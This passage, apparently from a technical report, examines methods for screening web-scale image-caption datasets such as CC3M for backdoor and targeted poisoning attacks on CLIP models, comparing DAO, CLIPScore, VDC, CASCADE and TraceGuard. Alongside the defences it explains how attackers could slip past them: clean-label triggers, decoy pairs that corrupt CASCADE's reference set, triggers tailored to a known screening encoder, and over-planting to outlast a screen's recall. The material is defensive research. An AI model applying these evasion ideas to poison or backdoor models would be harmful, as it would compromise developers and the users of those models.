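The wider gap in the last row does not by itself make DAO the better detector. Recall and AUROC depend on how a score ranks the samples, and raising every ratio to the same power would mostly stretch the scale. DAO helps when dimensionality differs from one part of the data to another. Anderberg and colleagues tested this on 480 artificial datasets, each made of two clusters. When both clusters had the same dimensionality, DAO did no better than the older methods. As the difference grew, the older methods got worse, and plain k-dist's AUROC fell by almost 0.01 for each extra dimension.

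They also found that DAO tended to do better on 393 real datasets. But outliers made up at least 1% of each dataset, and the largest dataset had about 515,000 items. Poison in web data can be a hundred times rarer, so the evidence for using DAO on CLIP has to come from tests on CLIP.

### Scoring in batches

Huang and colleagues don't compare each image with the entire dataset. Their procedure is:

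1. Train a CLIP model on all the suspect image-caption pairs.
2. Draw a random batch of 2,048 training images and compute their embeddings.
3. Find the 16 nearest neighbours of each image within the batch.
4. Calculate a score such as DAO for each image.
5. Repeat until every image has a score, and treat the highest as the most suspicious.

The captions matter only in the first step. Once the scoring model has learned from them, the detector needs only the images.

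Comparing images within batches of 2,048 takes fewer than 5 billion distance calculations, whereas comparing all 2.3 million with one another would take more than 5 trillion. Batching also seems important for accuracy. If the full dataset contains 230 poisoned images, each has 229 others as possible neighbours, so a search for its nearest 16 could find a dense cluster that doesn't look unusual. At that poison rate, a batch contains 0.2 poisoned images on average, so a poisoned image is usually the only one in its batch.

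This protection disappears if the attacker plants enough samples. Once a typical batch contains 17 poisoned images, each has 16 poisoned neighbours and may no longer look isolated. That would take a poison rate of about 0.8%. To reach that rate in CC3M, an attacker who relied on expired domains would have to buy most of them, since they host about 1% of the images. The instructions for the researchers' code, which appear in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*, suggest comparing suspect images with a small clean set when the poison rate may be high. Someone would have to assemble and check that set, which brings back some of the work of human curation.

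The same instructions recommend larger batches. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch would need about 170,000 images to contain 17 poisoned ones on average, so there is plenty of room to increase the batch size.

### How well it finds poison

Huang and colleagues tested the detector on eight kinds of backdoor attack. Some add a visible patch, and others blend in a second image, overlay a regular wave pattern, apply a photo filter or slightly warp the picture. One is a clean-label attack, in which the caption correctly describes the image, and two use several triggers. The researchers ran the main tests on the 2.3 million CC3M pairs they could still download, and further tests on Conceptual 12M and RedCaps, a dataset of captioned Reddit images. Because all eight attacks are backdoors, the results don't cover targeted poisoning.

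Density-based scores worked well overall, but detection was weaker when the image encoder was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, than when it was ResNet-50, an older and smaller convolutional network. With ViT-B/16, DAO reached an AUROC of only about 0.71 on clean-label attacks and 0.87 on attacks with several targets.

AUROC figures like these can sound better than they are. The table estimates what they mean in practice for a dataset with 230 poisoned pairs and a cut-off that discards 10% of the clean data, or about 230,000 pairs. It assumes that the scores of clean and poisoned images follow bell curves of equal width. The last row is for comparison and does not come from the study.

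| AUROC | Estimated recall | Poisoned pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (clean-label, ViT-B/16) | 31% | about 159 |
| 0.87 (several targets, ViT-B/16) | 62% | about 87 |
| 0.99 (for comparison) | 98% | about 5 |

Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, and the tail of the distribution matters most when a developer can remove only a little data. Still, 159 remaining pairs would be more than enough for an attacker, since Carlini and Terzis measured a clear effect with 75.

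The clean-label result is the most worrying, because these attacks also get past the similarity cut-offs that developers already use. They may be hard for DAO to detect because a banana photograph with a square in the corner can stay close to other banana photographs, especially if the encoder still relies partly on the banana.

### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran their detector on CC3M without planting any poison. The images it flagged included 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They make up about 0.03% of the dataset. Nobody seems to have put them there to attack a model, but there are more than twice as many of them as the 300 poisoned pairs that Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor.

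The researchers then checked whether CLIP models had learned a backdoor from these pictures. They searched for a pattern that, when added to any image, would make the model match that image to the cake caption. They tested the pattern by adding it to every image in the ImageNet validation set and including the cake caption as an extra class. On their own CC3M model, the pattern they recovered moved 92.4% of images into the cake class. The figure was 98.9% for a ResNet-50 model from OpenCLIP, a project that publishes open versions of CLIP, when they repeated the search and test on it. Huang, Erfani and colleagues give 98.8% for the OpenCLIP model on their project's web page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*.

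These success rates don't prove that the 798 pictures created a backdoor, because an optimisation method can often find a pattern that fools a model even if the training data contained no trigger. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found backdoors in models trained on clean data. A stronger test would be to recover patterns for other captions in the same way and compare their success rates, or to train a model without the cake pictures. The OpenCLIP model was also trained on Conceptual 12M, so attributing its result to the cake pictures assumes that this larger dataset contains enough of them. In the instructions for their code, the researchers state as fact that CC3M contains natural backdoors, but later say they "suspect" the cake pictures are examples.

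The cakes are useful evidence for a developer either way, because the detector found a large group of repeated pictures in a dataset that people had used for years, without a prior description of them. Removing near-duplicates might also have caught them, with less computation.

Many of the other high-scoring images were placeholders. When a photograph is no longer available, some websites return a standard "image not found" picture, which the dataset still pairs with the original caption. These placeholders count as false positives in a poison screen, but removing them does no harm and may help. The false-positive rate therefore overstates how much useful data the screen removes. The size of the overstatement depends on how many of the other false positives are photographs of rare subjects, which can also have distant neighbours.

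### The computing behind the 15 minutes

Huang and colleagues say their method can clean CC3M within 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, a type of data-centre chip. That is one GPU-hour, or roughly 640 images per second on each GPU, but it covers only the scoring. The scoring model first has to be trained on the suspect data, and each training run on the 2.3 million pairs took roughly 100 A100 GPU-hours, or about 25 hours on the same four GPUs. Training therefore accounts for about 99% of the computing.

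Even the full cost of screening a dataset of this size, one day on four GPUs, is modest for a research group, let alone a frontier developer. DeepSeek-R1 would need years to read the same samples one at a time. According to the project page, the method can handle "millions to billions of samples", but the experiments used millions, and training compute grows with the amount of data.

The extra compute matters less if the developer doesn't have to train the victim model twice. Huang and colleagues suggest using one encoder for detection and another for the finished model. A developer could train a small ResNet-50 model on the suspect data, use it to score the images, and then train a larger model on what remains. If the larger model took 10,000 GPU-hours, a scoring model that took 100 would add 1% to the training compute. If the finished model were also a ResNet-50, screening would roughly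 double the training compute.

This arrangement also avoids the weaker detection scores of ViT-B/16. A developer who wants to train a vision transformer can still screen the data with ResNet-50, because the screen produces a list of samples to remove, and any model can train on the rest.

The developer could instead train the victim model first and use its own encoder for scoring. If the scan finds nothing worrying, scoring is the only extra computation, but otherwise the model has to be retrained. This would suit a developer who expects most datasets to be clean. For a very expensive model, the small scoring model is safer, since discovering the poison after the main training run could waste most of the budget.

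The scoring model must be large enough to learn the backdoor. Otherwise, it will score poisoned images like ordinary photographs with a mark in the corner. The smallest model Carlini and Terzis tested never learned the backdoor. An attack too weak to affect the scoring model might still work on a much larger victim model. An attacker who knows which encoder the developer uses for screening could also try to design a trigger that this encoder would not learn but the victim model would.

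## Screening with ready-made encoders and vision-language models

Training the scoring model takes about 99% of the computation in Huang and colleagues' method. A developer could skip that step by screening with a ready-made model, such as OpenAI's public CLIP. But such a model has usually not been trained on the attacker's samples, so its embedding of an image may reveal little about whether the image is poisoned. The developer has to look for other signs of poison, such as a caption that doesn't fit its image or a phrase that recurs across unrelated images.

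### Comparing each image with its caption

The simplest test is CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between the embeddings that a ready-made CLIP model gives to an image and its caption. Schuhmann and colleagues filtered LAION-5B by CLIPScore, with a cut-off of 0.28. To screen for poisoned pairs, the developer removes those with the lowest scores.

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested the CLIPScore filter on 19 attacks, of which eight target models that match images with text, nine target vision-language models, which write text about an image, and two target image encoders. The filter caught 97.4% of the poison in Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor and all of it in their targeted poisoning, while removing less than 5% of the clean data. Across all 19 attacks, however, it caught an average of only 36.5% of the poison and removed 4.6% of the clean data. It caught more than 93%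 of the poison in six attacks and less than 27% in the other thirteen.

An attack can pass this test if its images and captions fit each other, as they do when the square appears only on real photographs of bananas. Other attacks take more work to construct. Shadowcast links one concept to another through pairs that each look plausible, and CLIPScore caught none of them. The concept-guided backdoor uses something that already appears in ordinary photographs instead of an artificial trigger.

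Another attack, BadCLIP, tunes the trigger to move the image's embedding towards the target caption. Li and colleagues report contradictory results on whether CLIPScore detects this attack. CLIPScore caught 97.7% of BadCLIP's poisoned pairs in their main comparison, but only 2% in a separate experiment at a similar false positive rate. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

Even when CLIPScore works, catching the last few poisoned pairs means discarding a lot of clean data. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on nine backdoor attacks on CC3M. Its average AUROC was 0.961, but a cut-off that caught every poisoned pair also removed 45.8% of the clean ones. Many clean captions describe their images only loosely, so the scores of clean and poisoned pairs overlap.

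If a public CLIP model has itself trained on samples from the same attacker, it will match images containing the square to captions about bananas and give the poisoned pairs high scores. A model trained before the attack can't have this problem, which is a reason to prefer an older one for this test.

### Questioning a vision-language model

A vision-language model can check a caption in more detail than a single similarity score can. Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC), a method from 2024, uses such a model to answer questions about the image and compares the answers with the text. The developer then removes the pairs whose answers don't match the text.

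VDC had the highest average recall of the three existing filters that Li and colleagues tested, at 46.9%, but it also removed 23.0% of the clean data. On the patch backdoor, it caught 98.4% of the poison at an FPR of 31.0%. Its recall there was one percentage point higher than CLIPScore's, but it discarded almost seven times as much clean data. On BadCLIP++, a stealthier successor to BadCLIP, it caught 89.7% of the poison, compared with 26.3% for CLIPScore. On targeted poisoning, its recall of 32.0% barely exceeded its FPR of 31.0%, so removing pairs at random would have worked about as well.

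The false positive rate is probably high because a caption may name a person, place or occasion that a model can't confirm from the image. DeepSeek-R1 had a similar problem with text. A more capable vision-language model might make fewer of these mistakes, but if it only checked whether the text fits the image, it would still miss a trigger in a truthfully captioned photograph.

### CASCADE

Chen and colleagues designed CASCADE for the image-caption pairs that CLIPScore can't classify with confidence. It first compares each caption with one that would suit the image, then compares the doubtful captions with those of the most suspicious pairs.

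The first stage needs a ready-made CLIP model and a small network from ClipCap, an image-captioning model. The network converts an image's embedding into the embedding of a suitable caption. For an image $x$ with caption $t$ and predicted caption $\hat t$, the consistency score is

$$\Delta(x,t)=\left|\kappa(x,\hat t)-\kappa(x,t)\right|$$

where $\kappa$ is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. Suppose a harbour photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with its predicted caption and 0.12 with the attacker's caption about bananas. Its score is 0.18, which is suspicious. A blurry photograph might have a similarity of only 0.16 with its true caption, and CLIPScore would flag it. If the predicted caption does hardly better, at 0.18, the consistency score is 0.02 and the photograph passes. The prediction corrects for images that match every caption poorly. However, the formula ignores the sign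 of the difference, so a caption that fits much better than the prediction also gets a high score.

Chen and colleagues then fit a Gaussian mixture model to the scores. The model represents their distribution as a blend of three bell curves and estimates the position, width and size of each. The method accepts a pair as clean if it has a more than 80% probability of belonging to the curve with the lowest average score. It treats the 100 highest-scoring pairs as poisoned and leaves the rest undecided. The first stage accepts only a limited part of the clean data, so much is left for the second stage to sort.

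The second stage relies on the attacker's captions resembling one another. An attacker who wants to link a square to bananas will probably use many captions that mention bananas. The captions of the 100 presumed poisoned pairs form a reference set. Each undecided caption gets a nonconformity score $\alpha$, which is 1 minus its average similarity to the reference captions, so a low score means a close resemblance. Each reference caption also gets a score, $\alpha_i$, from its similarity to the other 99. The method turns these scores into a conformal p-value:

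$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\}}{q+1}$$

Here $q$ is the size of the reference set, and the numerator counts the reference captions that score at least as high as the one under test. The developer keeps every pair whose p-value is no higher than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, such as 0.05. If 60 of 100 reference captions score at least as high as a caption about bananas, that caption's p-value is 61/101, or about 0.60, and the developer removes the pair. If a caption about a dog on a beach scores higher than all 100, its p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01, and the developer keeps the pair.

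Since this stage uses only the captions, it can't distinguish a poisoned pair about bananas from a clean one. CASCADE is likely to keep a clean photograph of bananas only if the first stage has already accepted it. Its false positives may therefore mostly involve the attacker's chosen subject, and a model trained on the remaining data might recognize that subject less well.

Chen and colleagues tested CASCADE on nine backdoor attacks on CC3M, at a poison rate of 0.5%. On average, a cut-off that caught every poisoned pair also removed 5.79% of the clean ones, and the AUROC was 0.9867. Screening all 3.3 million pairs this way would remove about 190,000 clean pairs along with about 16,500 poisoned ones. The researchers could find this cut-off because they knew which pairs were poisoned, but a developer would have to choose one without knowing.

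CASCADE's AUROC was 0.9999 for seven of the attacks, 0.945 for the clean-label attack and 0.936 for BadCLIP. Catching all the poison in the last two cases required discarding 11.5% and 15.4% of the clean data, respectively. CASCADE is thus weakest against attacks that make the image fit its caption. Its performance did not depend on the choice of target. The AUROC stayed above 0.98 when the researchers used volcanoes instead of bananas as the target, or planted backdoors for two or three targets at once. For a dataset with captions in several languages, the developer may have to train a new captioning network.

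### What CASCADE's guarantee assumes

Chen and colleagues prove that the second stage accepts a poisoned pair with probability at most $\epsilon$. The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the reference captions and the poisoned caption under test behave like random draws from the same group. The poisoned caption is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places when all the captions are ranked by score. With a tolerance of 0.05, the developer accepts it only if it lands in one of the last five places, which has a probability of 5/101.

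In practice, the reference captions come from the pairs with the largest consistency scores rather than from a random draw, and the poisoned pairs that reach the second stage have smaller scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the assumption is a reasonable approximation because between 92% and 98% of the reference pairs were poisoned. The poisoned reference pairs could still differ from the rest of the poison. An attacker might exploit the difference by planting a few hundred crudely mismatched pairs about cars, which would fill the reference set while subtler pairs about bananas went through.

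The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned pairs that the first stage has already accepted as clean, and it doesn't limit how much clean data the method removes or how many poisoned pairs remain. If the second stage accepted 5% of 16,500 poisoned pairs, about 825 would stay in the dataset, more than the 300 that Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor. The lowest possible p-value with 100 references is 1/101, so even the strictest usable tolerance could let through about 160.

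CASCADE may also work less well when poison is rarer. The main tests used 50 times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked, and the lowest rate that Chen and colleagues tried was 0.3%. For the patch attack at 0.5%, the 400 pairs with the highest consistency scores included about 363 poisoned and 37 clean ones. With one-fiftieth of the poison and otherwise similar scores, the same range of scores would contain about 7 poisoned pairs and 37 clean ones, so most of the reference set would be clean. When the researchers deliberately built a similar reference set from 10 poisoned pairs and 40 clean ones, the AUROC for the patch attack fell from 0.9999 to 0.92. That is surprisingly good for such a contaminated set, but a developer would have to discard much more clean data.

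### Patterns that an attacker has to repeat

CLIPScore, VDC and the first stage of CASCADE all judge one pair at a time. Li and colleagues instead begin with what any successful attack needs. A few hundred samples among millions can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. Each sample has a gradient, which determines how training on that sample changes the model's parameters. For one layer of the model, the overlap between the gradients of samples $i$ and $j$ is

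$$\langle g_i,g_j\rangle=\langle h_i,h_j\rangle\,\langle\delta_i,\delta_j\rangle$$

where $h$ is the input that the layer receives for a sample and $\delta$ describes how the loss changes with the layer's output. Two samples reinforce each other when the model represents them similarly and the same change in output lowers the loss on both.

Poisoned samples that were completely different from one another would be hard to screen for, but their effects on the model would largely cancel out. Effective samples have to share something, such as a trigger, a phrase or a link between two concepts. Li and colleagues say their derivation can't guarantee that a ready-made encoder will represent whatever the samples share, so they tested it. They weakened five attacks while keeping the number of poisoned samples the same, and found that the less effective an attack became, the harder it was to tell its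 poisoned samples from clean ones.

The TraceGuard method uses a ready-made CLIP model to compare each sample with its 10 nearest neighbours, and calculates six features. The table illustrates these features with a harbour photograph whose caption is about bananas.

| Feature | What it measures | Harbour photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text support | Similarity between the caption and the captions of the nearest images | Low, because those captions describe harbours |
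| Text-to-image support | Similarity between the image and the images of the nearest captions | Low, because those images show bananas |
| Neighbour disagreement | Whether going to image neighbours and then text neighbours leads to the same samples as the reverse order | High, because one route ends at harbours and the other at bananas |
| Support gap | How much less similar the sample is to its neighbours when compared through the other modality | High |
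| Phrase frequency | Share of the dataset that contains the caption's most common phrase | High if the attacker often reuses a phrase |
| Erasure gain | How much closer the caption gets to those of the nearest images when one phrase is deleted | High if the caption also mentions a harbour |

The first feature, for example, is

$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_x^k(i)}\langle e_y(y_i),e_y(y_j)\rangle$$

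where $N_x^k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest images to image $i$, and $e_y(y_i)$ is the embedding of its caption. Unlike CLIPScore, this formula compares captions with captions.

Different features detect different attacks. At a 5% false positive rate, neighbour disagreement alone caught 90% of Shadowcast's poisoned samples but only 9% of those from the text-guided backdoor, which uses an ordinary word as part of its trigger. Phrase frequency caught all of the text-guided backdoor's samples but only 2% of Shadowcast's. Averaging the six features would dilute a strong signal with several weak ones.

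TraceGuard therefore sorts the dataset into five rankings. One uses only neighbour disagreement, and another uses each sample's most suspicious rank on any feature. TraceGuard counts how many rankings place each sample in the top 10%. A poisoned sample is more likely to rank high in several than a clean but unusual photograph, which may rank high in one. The method picks the ranking whose top samples have the highest counts and takes its upper part as a first list of suspected samples. It then revises this list by searching for uncommon phrases that many of them share, or for a sharp drop in the values of a feature.

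The revision can matter more than the rankings. For MP-Nav, another attack that links one concept to another, the first list contained 5% of the poison and 20.1% of the clean data, while the final, revised list contained all of the poison and 4.4% of the clean data.

Across the 19 attacks, TraceGuard caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples at an FPR of 5.4%. Its recall never fell below 90%. The table gives recall followed by FPR for some of the attacks.

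| Attack | CLIPScore | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4% / 4.6% | 98.4% / 31.0% | 100% / 4.5% |
| Targeted poisoning | 100% / 4.8% | 32.0% / 31.0% | 100% / 4.8% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% / 4.9% | 89.7% / 31.0% | 100% / 4.7% |
| Text-guided backdoor | 9.1% / 4.8% | 74.7% / 65.5% | 100% / 5.3% |
| Shadowcast | 0% / 5.2% | 14.0% / 23.4% | 100% / 7.4% |
| BadMLLM | 6.5% / 4.4% | 11.6% / 7.8% | 99.5% / 16.2% |
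| Mean of all 19 | 36.5% / 4.6% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 98.4% / 5.4% |

These results come from fairly small datasets. The tests on CC3M used 100,000 pairs, and the largest dataset had about 592,000 samples. The poison rates were also higher than a web attacker would need. The BadCLIP++ figures, for instance, imply a rate of about 0.3%.

### How much depends on the encoder

TraceGuard's average recall of 98.4% also depends on its encoder, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32. Li and colleagues repeated the 19 tests with four other encoders, leaving all the settings unchanged. They report results for each attack separately, and the figures below are averages of those results. OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 has the same architecture as the default encoder but different training, and SigLIP is a related model from Google.

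| Encoder | Mean recall | Mean FPR |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98.4% | 5.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.4% | 6.4% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 5.3% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63.3% | 12.7% |
| SigLIP Base | 28.1% | 9.1% |

This may be because the method's thresholds suit the default encoder and need adjusting for the others. But a developer who doesn't know which samples are poisoned has no obvious way to adjust them. Another possible explanation is that each encoder represents only some triggers. TraceGuard caught all of the BadCLIP++ poison with ResNet-50 and 1% of it with ViT-B/16. On C² Attack, which works by confusing concepts, it caught none of the poison with ResNet-50 and 99.6% with ViT-B/16. A developer could run several encoders and remove everything that any of them flags, but this would also remove more clean data.

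### Does the neighbourhood detector work without training?

Huang and colleagues' detector would need much less compute if it also worked with a ready-made encoder. Two papers from 2026 report very different results from tests of the detector.

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with Huang and colleagues' detector, which they call Detect-CLIP. Detect-CLIP caught an average of 7.4% of the poison at an FPR of 3.8%, only slightly better than removing samples at random. Chen and colleagues found that DAO, one of the detector's scores, came close to CASCADE. Catching every poisoned pair required removing an average of 7.85% of the clean data with DAO, compared with 5.79% with CASCADE.

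Some of the numbers Chen and colleagues report for DAO are inconsistent with each other. For the patch attack, they report that a cut-off catching all the poison removes 2.06% of the clean pairs. That means every poisoned pair scores higher than at least 97.94% of the clean ones, so the AUROC must be at least 0.979, but the paper gives 0.953. By the same reasoning, the AUROC for an attack that blends a second image into the photograph should be at least 0.967, but the paper gives 0.845. Even if the lower AUROCs are correct, DAO does far better than Detect-CLIP.

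Differences between the attacks explain only part of the gap. Many of Li and colleagues' attacks target vision-language models, which Huang and colleagues did not design their detector for. But both teams tested the patch backdoor and targeted poisoning. With a ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9986 for the patch backdoor and 0.9996 for targeted poisoning. In Li and colleagues' tests, Detect-CLIP caught 4.8% of the patch poison at an FPR of 4.95%. It removed no samples in the targeted poisoning test or in two others, which may be due to a badly chosen cut-off. A bad cut-off can't explain the patch result, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.9986 should catch nearly all the poison when it removes 5% of the data.

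A higher poison rate is not a convincing explanation either, because Huang and colleagues report that their detector still found poison when the poison rate was 10%.

The two later papers most likely got different results because they used different encoders. Huang and colleagues' procedure begins by training a CLIP model on the suspect data, but neither later paper states which encoder its detector used. Li and colleagues list Detect-CLIP among the filters that a developer applies before training, so they may have used a ready-made encoder. If so, and if Chen and colleagues followed the original procedure, both sets of results could be correct.

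Two measurements support this. In Bansal and colleagues' tests, a trigger moved a photograph's embedding much less in a clean CLIP model than in a poisoned one. A clean encoder would therefore probably still place a harbour photograph with the square near other harbour photographs. Li and colleagues also measured how densely images cluster in a ready-made encoder, using a simpler score than DAO. At a 5% false positive rate, this score caught 3% to 7% of the poisoned images in four of five attacks.

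Huang and colleagues' own results are less clear about whether DAO needs an encoder that has learned the backdoor. The clean-label attack worked on 95% of test images with ResNet-50, and DAO detected it with an AUROC of 0.97. With ViT-B/16, the attack worked on only 19% and the AUROC fell to 0.71, which is consistent with DAO needing such an encoder. But an attack that slightly warps the image worked on only 12% of test images with ViT-B/16, and DAO still reached an AUROC of 0.956. An encoder may learn to represent a trigger distinctly without learning to connect it to the attacker's target.

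Researchers could test whether the detector works as well with a public CLIP model by running it twice on the same poisoned copy of CC3M, once with the public model and once with a model trained on that copy. Until someone runs this test, a developer who wants to use the detector should budget for training the scoring model.

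## Deciding how much to remove and testing the result

A detector ranks image-caption pairs by how suspicious they look, but the developer has to decide how many of the most suspicious pairs to remove. The best cut-off depends on how much poison the data contains and how well the detector separates it from clean data, and the developer knows neither.

### How many clean pairs go with each poisoned one

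Suppose that a dataset of 3 million pairs contains 300 poisoned ones, and that a screen catches all of them at an FPR of 5%. The screen also removes about 150,000 clean pairs, so only about one in 500 of the removed pairs is poisoned. For a dataset of $N$ pairs with $n$ poisoned ones, a screen with recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$ gives

$$\text{poisoned share of removed pairs}=\frac{rn}{rn+f(N-n)}$$

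The share gets much smaller if the same 300 pairs are in a dataset of 5 billion, which is slightly smaller than LAION-5B.

| Dataset size | Poisoned pairs | Clean pairs removed | Poisoned share of removed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 300 | about 150,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 5 billion | 300 | about 250 million | 1 in 830,000 |

Both rows use 300 poisoned pairs because the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset, although Carlini and Terzis tested this only on datasets of up to 3 million pairs.

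For half of the removed pairs to be poisoned, the FPR would have to be 0.01% in the smaller dataset and 0.000006% in the larger one. TraceGuard, the neighbourhood-and-phrase method of Li and colleagues, removed no clean samples in three of its 19 tests, but its average FPR was 5.4%.

A developer therefore can't easily tell from the removed pairs whether anyone attacked the dataset. At five seconds per pair, a person checking removed pairs at random would need about 40 minutes to find one poisoned pair in the smaller dataset and about 1,150 hours in the larger one. Checking the highest-scoring pairs first is faster, and Huang and colleagues found the birthday cakes in CC3M this way.

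But screening can still be worthwhile when only a low share of the removed pairs are poisoned. The developer loses 5% of the clean data in both cases, and the loss hardly matters if the model performs just as well without that data. The developer can test this by training a model on what remains.

### Training on what remains

Huang and colleagues did this with nine poisoned copies of CC3M. They removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, which measure how isolated an image is from its neighbours, and trained a ResNet-50 CLIP model from scratch on the rest. The table gives the ASR and the accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs before and after removal. The numbers of poisoned pairs are calculated from the poison rates.

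| Attack | Poisoned pairs | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | about 230 | 100% → 0% | 17.0% → 16.2% |
| Patch with true captions | about 1,600 | 95.0% → 0% | 17.1% → 16.7% |
| Photo filter | about 2,300 | 78.7% → 9.6% | 16.7% → 16.1% |
| Slight warping | about 2,300 | 83.8% → 0.5% | 16.2% → 16.7% |
| Blended second image | about 2,300 | 75.9% → 0.6% | 16.8% → 15.8% |
| Wave pattern | about 2,300 | 67.3% → 0.2% | 16.3% → 16.4% |
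| Three triggers, one target | about 2,300 | 79.5% → 0.6% | 16.5% → 16.7% |
| Three triggers, several targets | about 2,300 | 74.7% → 15.0% | 16.2% → 16.4% |
| Targeted poisoning | about 230 | 100% → 0% | 16.8% → 16.3% |

The ASR fell below 1% for seven of the nine attacks, while average accuracy fell only from 16.6% to 16.4%. At most 1% of the removed pairs were poisoned, so the developer would have discarded about 230,000 clean pairs with little effect on average accuracy.

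These models are weak because CC3M is small, and a better model might lose more. Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' image embeddings and tested them on seven datasets. This second measure was less reassuring for the attack with three triggers and one target. After removal, average accuracy fell from 57.3% to 54.2%, and accuracy on food photographs fell from 54.4% to 47.1%. For six of the other seven attacks tested this way, the average changed by less than one percentage point. The drop for the three-trigger attack could be a real loss or just variation between training runs.

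Removing only 1% of the data, about 23,000 pairs, stopped the patch attack. Huang and colleagues say that 5% is enough for other triggers, but elsewhere they recommend 5% to 10%. Even after a 10% cut, the photo-filter trigger still worked on almost a tenth of test images, so the right percentage depends on an attack that the developer hasn't identified.

Changing the training procedure can compensate for some of the poisoned samples the screen misses. When Huang and colleagues added a training objective that also compares images with similar images, the ASR after the 10% cut was at most 0.3% for all nine attacks, and accuracy rose to between 17.4% and 17.9%. In their tests, SafeCLIP without a prior screen did not stop targeted poisoning at all.

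Chen and colleagues got even better results with CASCADE, which looks for mismatched captions and then for others that resemble them. Screening reduced the average ASR across nine attacks from 80.4% to 0.12%, while accuracy fell from 58.9% to 58.2%. Training on CC3M alone usually gives far lower accuracy, so the researchers probably continued training an existing CLIP model. Their result may not apply to a model trained from scratch.

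Another test kept only the pairs that CASCADE's first stage accepts as clean. Accuracy fell to 30.2% because this stage accepts so few pairs. The average attack success rate was still 14.0%, mainly because BadCLIP continued to work on 89.3% of test images. A very strict screen can therefore make the model much less accurate without stopping every attack.

### Choosing the amount automatically

TraceGuard automatically sets how much to remove from each dataset. Li and colleagues compared this with removing a fixed 5%. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after training.

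| Attack | No removal | Fixed 5% | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-guided backdoor | 31.1% | 58.9% | 0.9% |
| Concept-guided backdoor | 68.3% | 68.5% | 0% |
| BadCLIP++ | 91.4% | 84.6% | 3.2% |
| MP-Nav | 94.3% | 74.3% | 0.7% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so the first row is only weak evidence that removing 5% made the attack stronger. In a separate experiment with three runs and no removal, the ASR for this attack had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points.

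On BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav, TraceGuard also removed 5% of the data, so its advantage there came from choosing different samples. In another test on BadCLIP++, removing the same number of samples at random left the ASR at 88.8%, compared with 4.2% for TraceGuard and 5.6% when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned samples.

The amount removed matters more when there is more poison than a fixed cut can remove. When BadCLIP++ samples made up 20% of the dataset, TraceGuard removed 20.07% of the data and reduced the attack success rate from 99.2% to 4.0%, while a fixed cut of 5% left it at 97.6%. An attacker is unlikely to control a fifth of a web-scale dataset, but could control that much of a small fine-tuning dataset.

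Screening sometimes reduces accuracy even when it removes no clean data. When Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned samples that TraceGuard had found, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 69.7% for MP-Nav and from 90.2% to 69.7% for Shadowcast. The model was apparently also learning something useful from the poisoned samples. A developer who saw such a drop might wrongly conclude that the screen had removed too much clean data.

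### The poison that remains

A screen can catch most of the poisoned samples and still fail to stop the attack. In the clearest example, TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poisoned image-caption pairs from ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that alters captions, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% to 94.0%.

Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment to find out why. They trained models on the same dataset after removing different groups of pairs.

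| Pairs removed | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Only the poisoned pairs that TraceGuard caught | 79.0% |
| Everything that TraceGuard flagged | 91.7% |
| All poisoned pairs | 1.6% |

The poisoned pairs that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack. The recall figures for this attack are consistent with 900 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 100,000, which would mean TraceGuard left about 78. Carlini and Terzis's patch backdoor works differently, but 75 poisoned pairs were enough for it in the smaller datasets they tested.

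The attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs left after screening, $n(1-r)$. A recall of 90% reduces 300 poisoned pairs to 30, which may be too few for the attack to work. But an attacker who expects that recall can plant 3,000 and still have 300 left. At 99% recall, the attacker would need to plant 30,000, which would still be cheap to obtain through expired domains unless the developer also checked image hashes. These figures assume that recall stays the same as the attacker plants more samples, which it may not.

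It is also hard to say how many poisoned pairs can remain without the attack working. Chen and colleagues poisoned about 16,500 pairs in CC3M, and CASCADE's recall on the warping attack was 98.3%. At that rate, the screen would have missed about 285 poisoned pairs, but the attack never worked on the model they trained after screening. The missed pairs may have been the least effective ones, or continuing to train an existing model may have made the backdoor harder to learn. They may also have used a stricter cut-off for the training data. With ToxicTextCLIP, far fewer poisoned pairs were enough for the attack to work. A developer therefore has to test the trained model as well as count the poisoned pairs that the screen missed.

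### Screening data that contains no poison

Many datasets may contain no poison. Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on several clean datasets, and it removed 5.0% of CC3M and between 5% and 10% of the two parts of COCO, a collection of photographs with captions written for research.

Combining datasets made the problem worse. TraceGuard removed 20.0% of a mixture with equal numbers of samples from CC3M, CIRR (a dataset for image search) and the two parts of COCO.

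| Part of the mixture | Share removed |
|---|---|
| CC3M | 41.4% |
| CIRR | 25.8% |
| COCO, training part | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation part | 5.7% |

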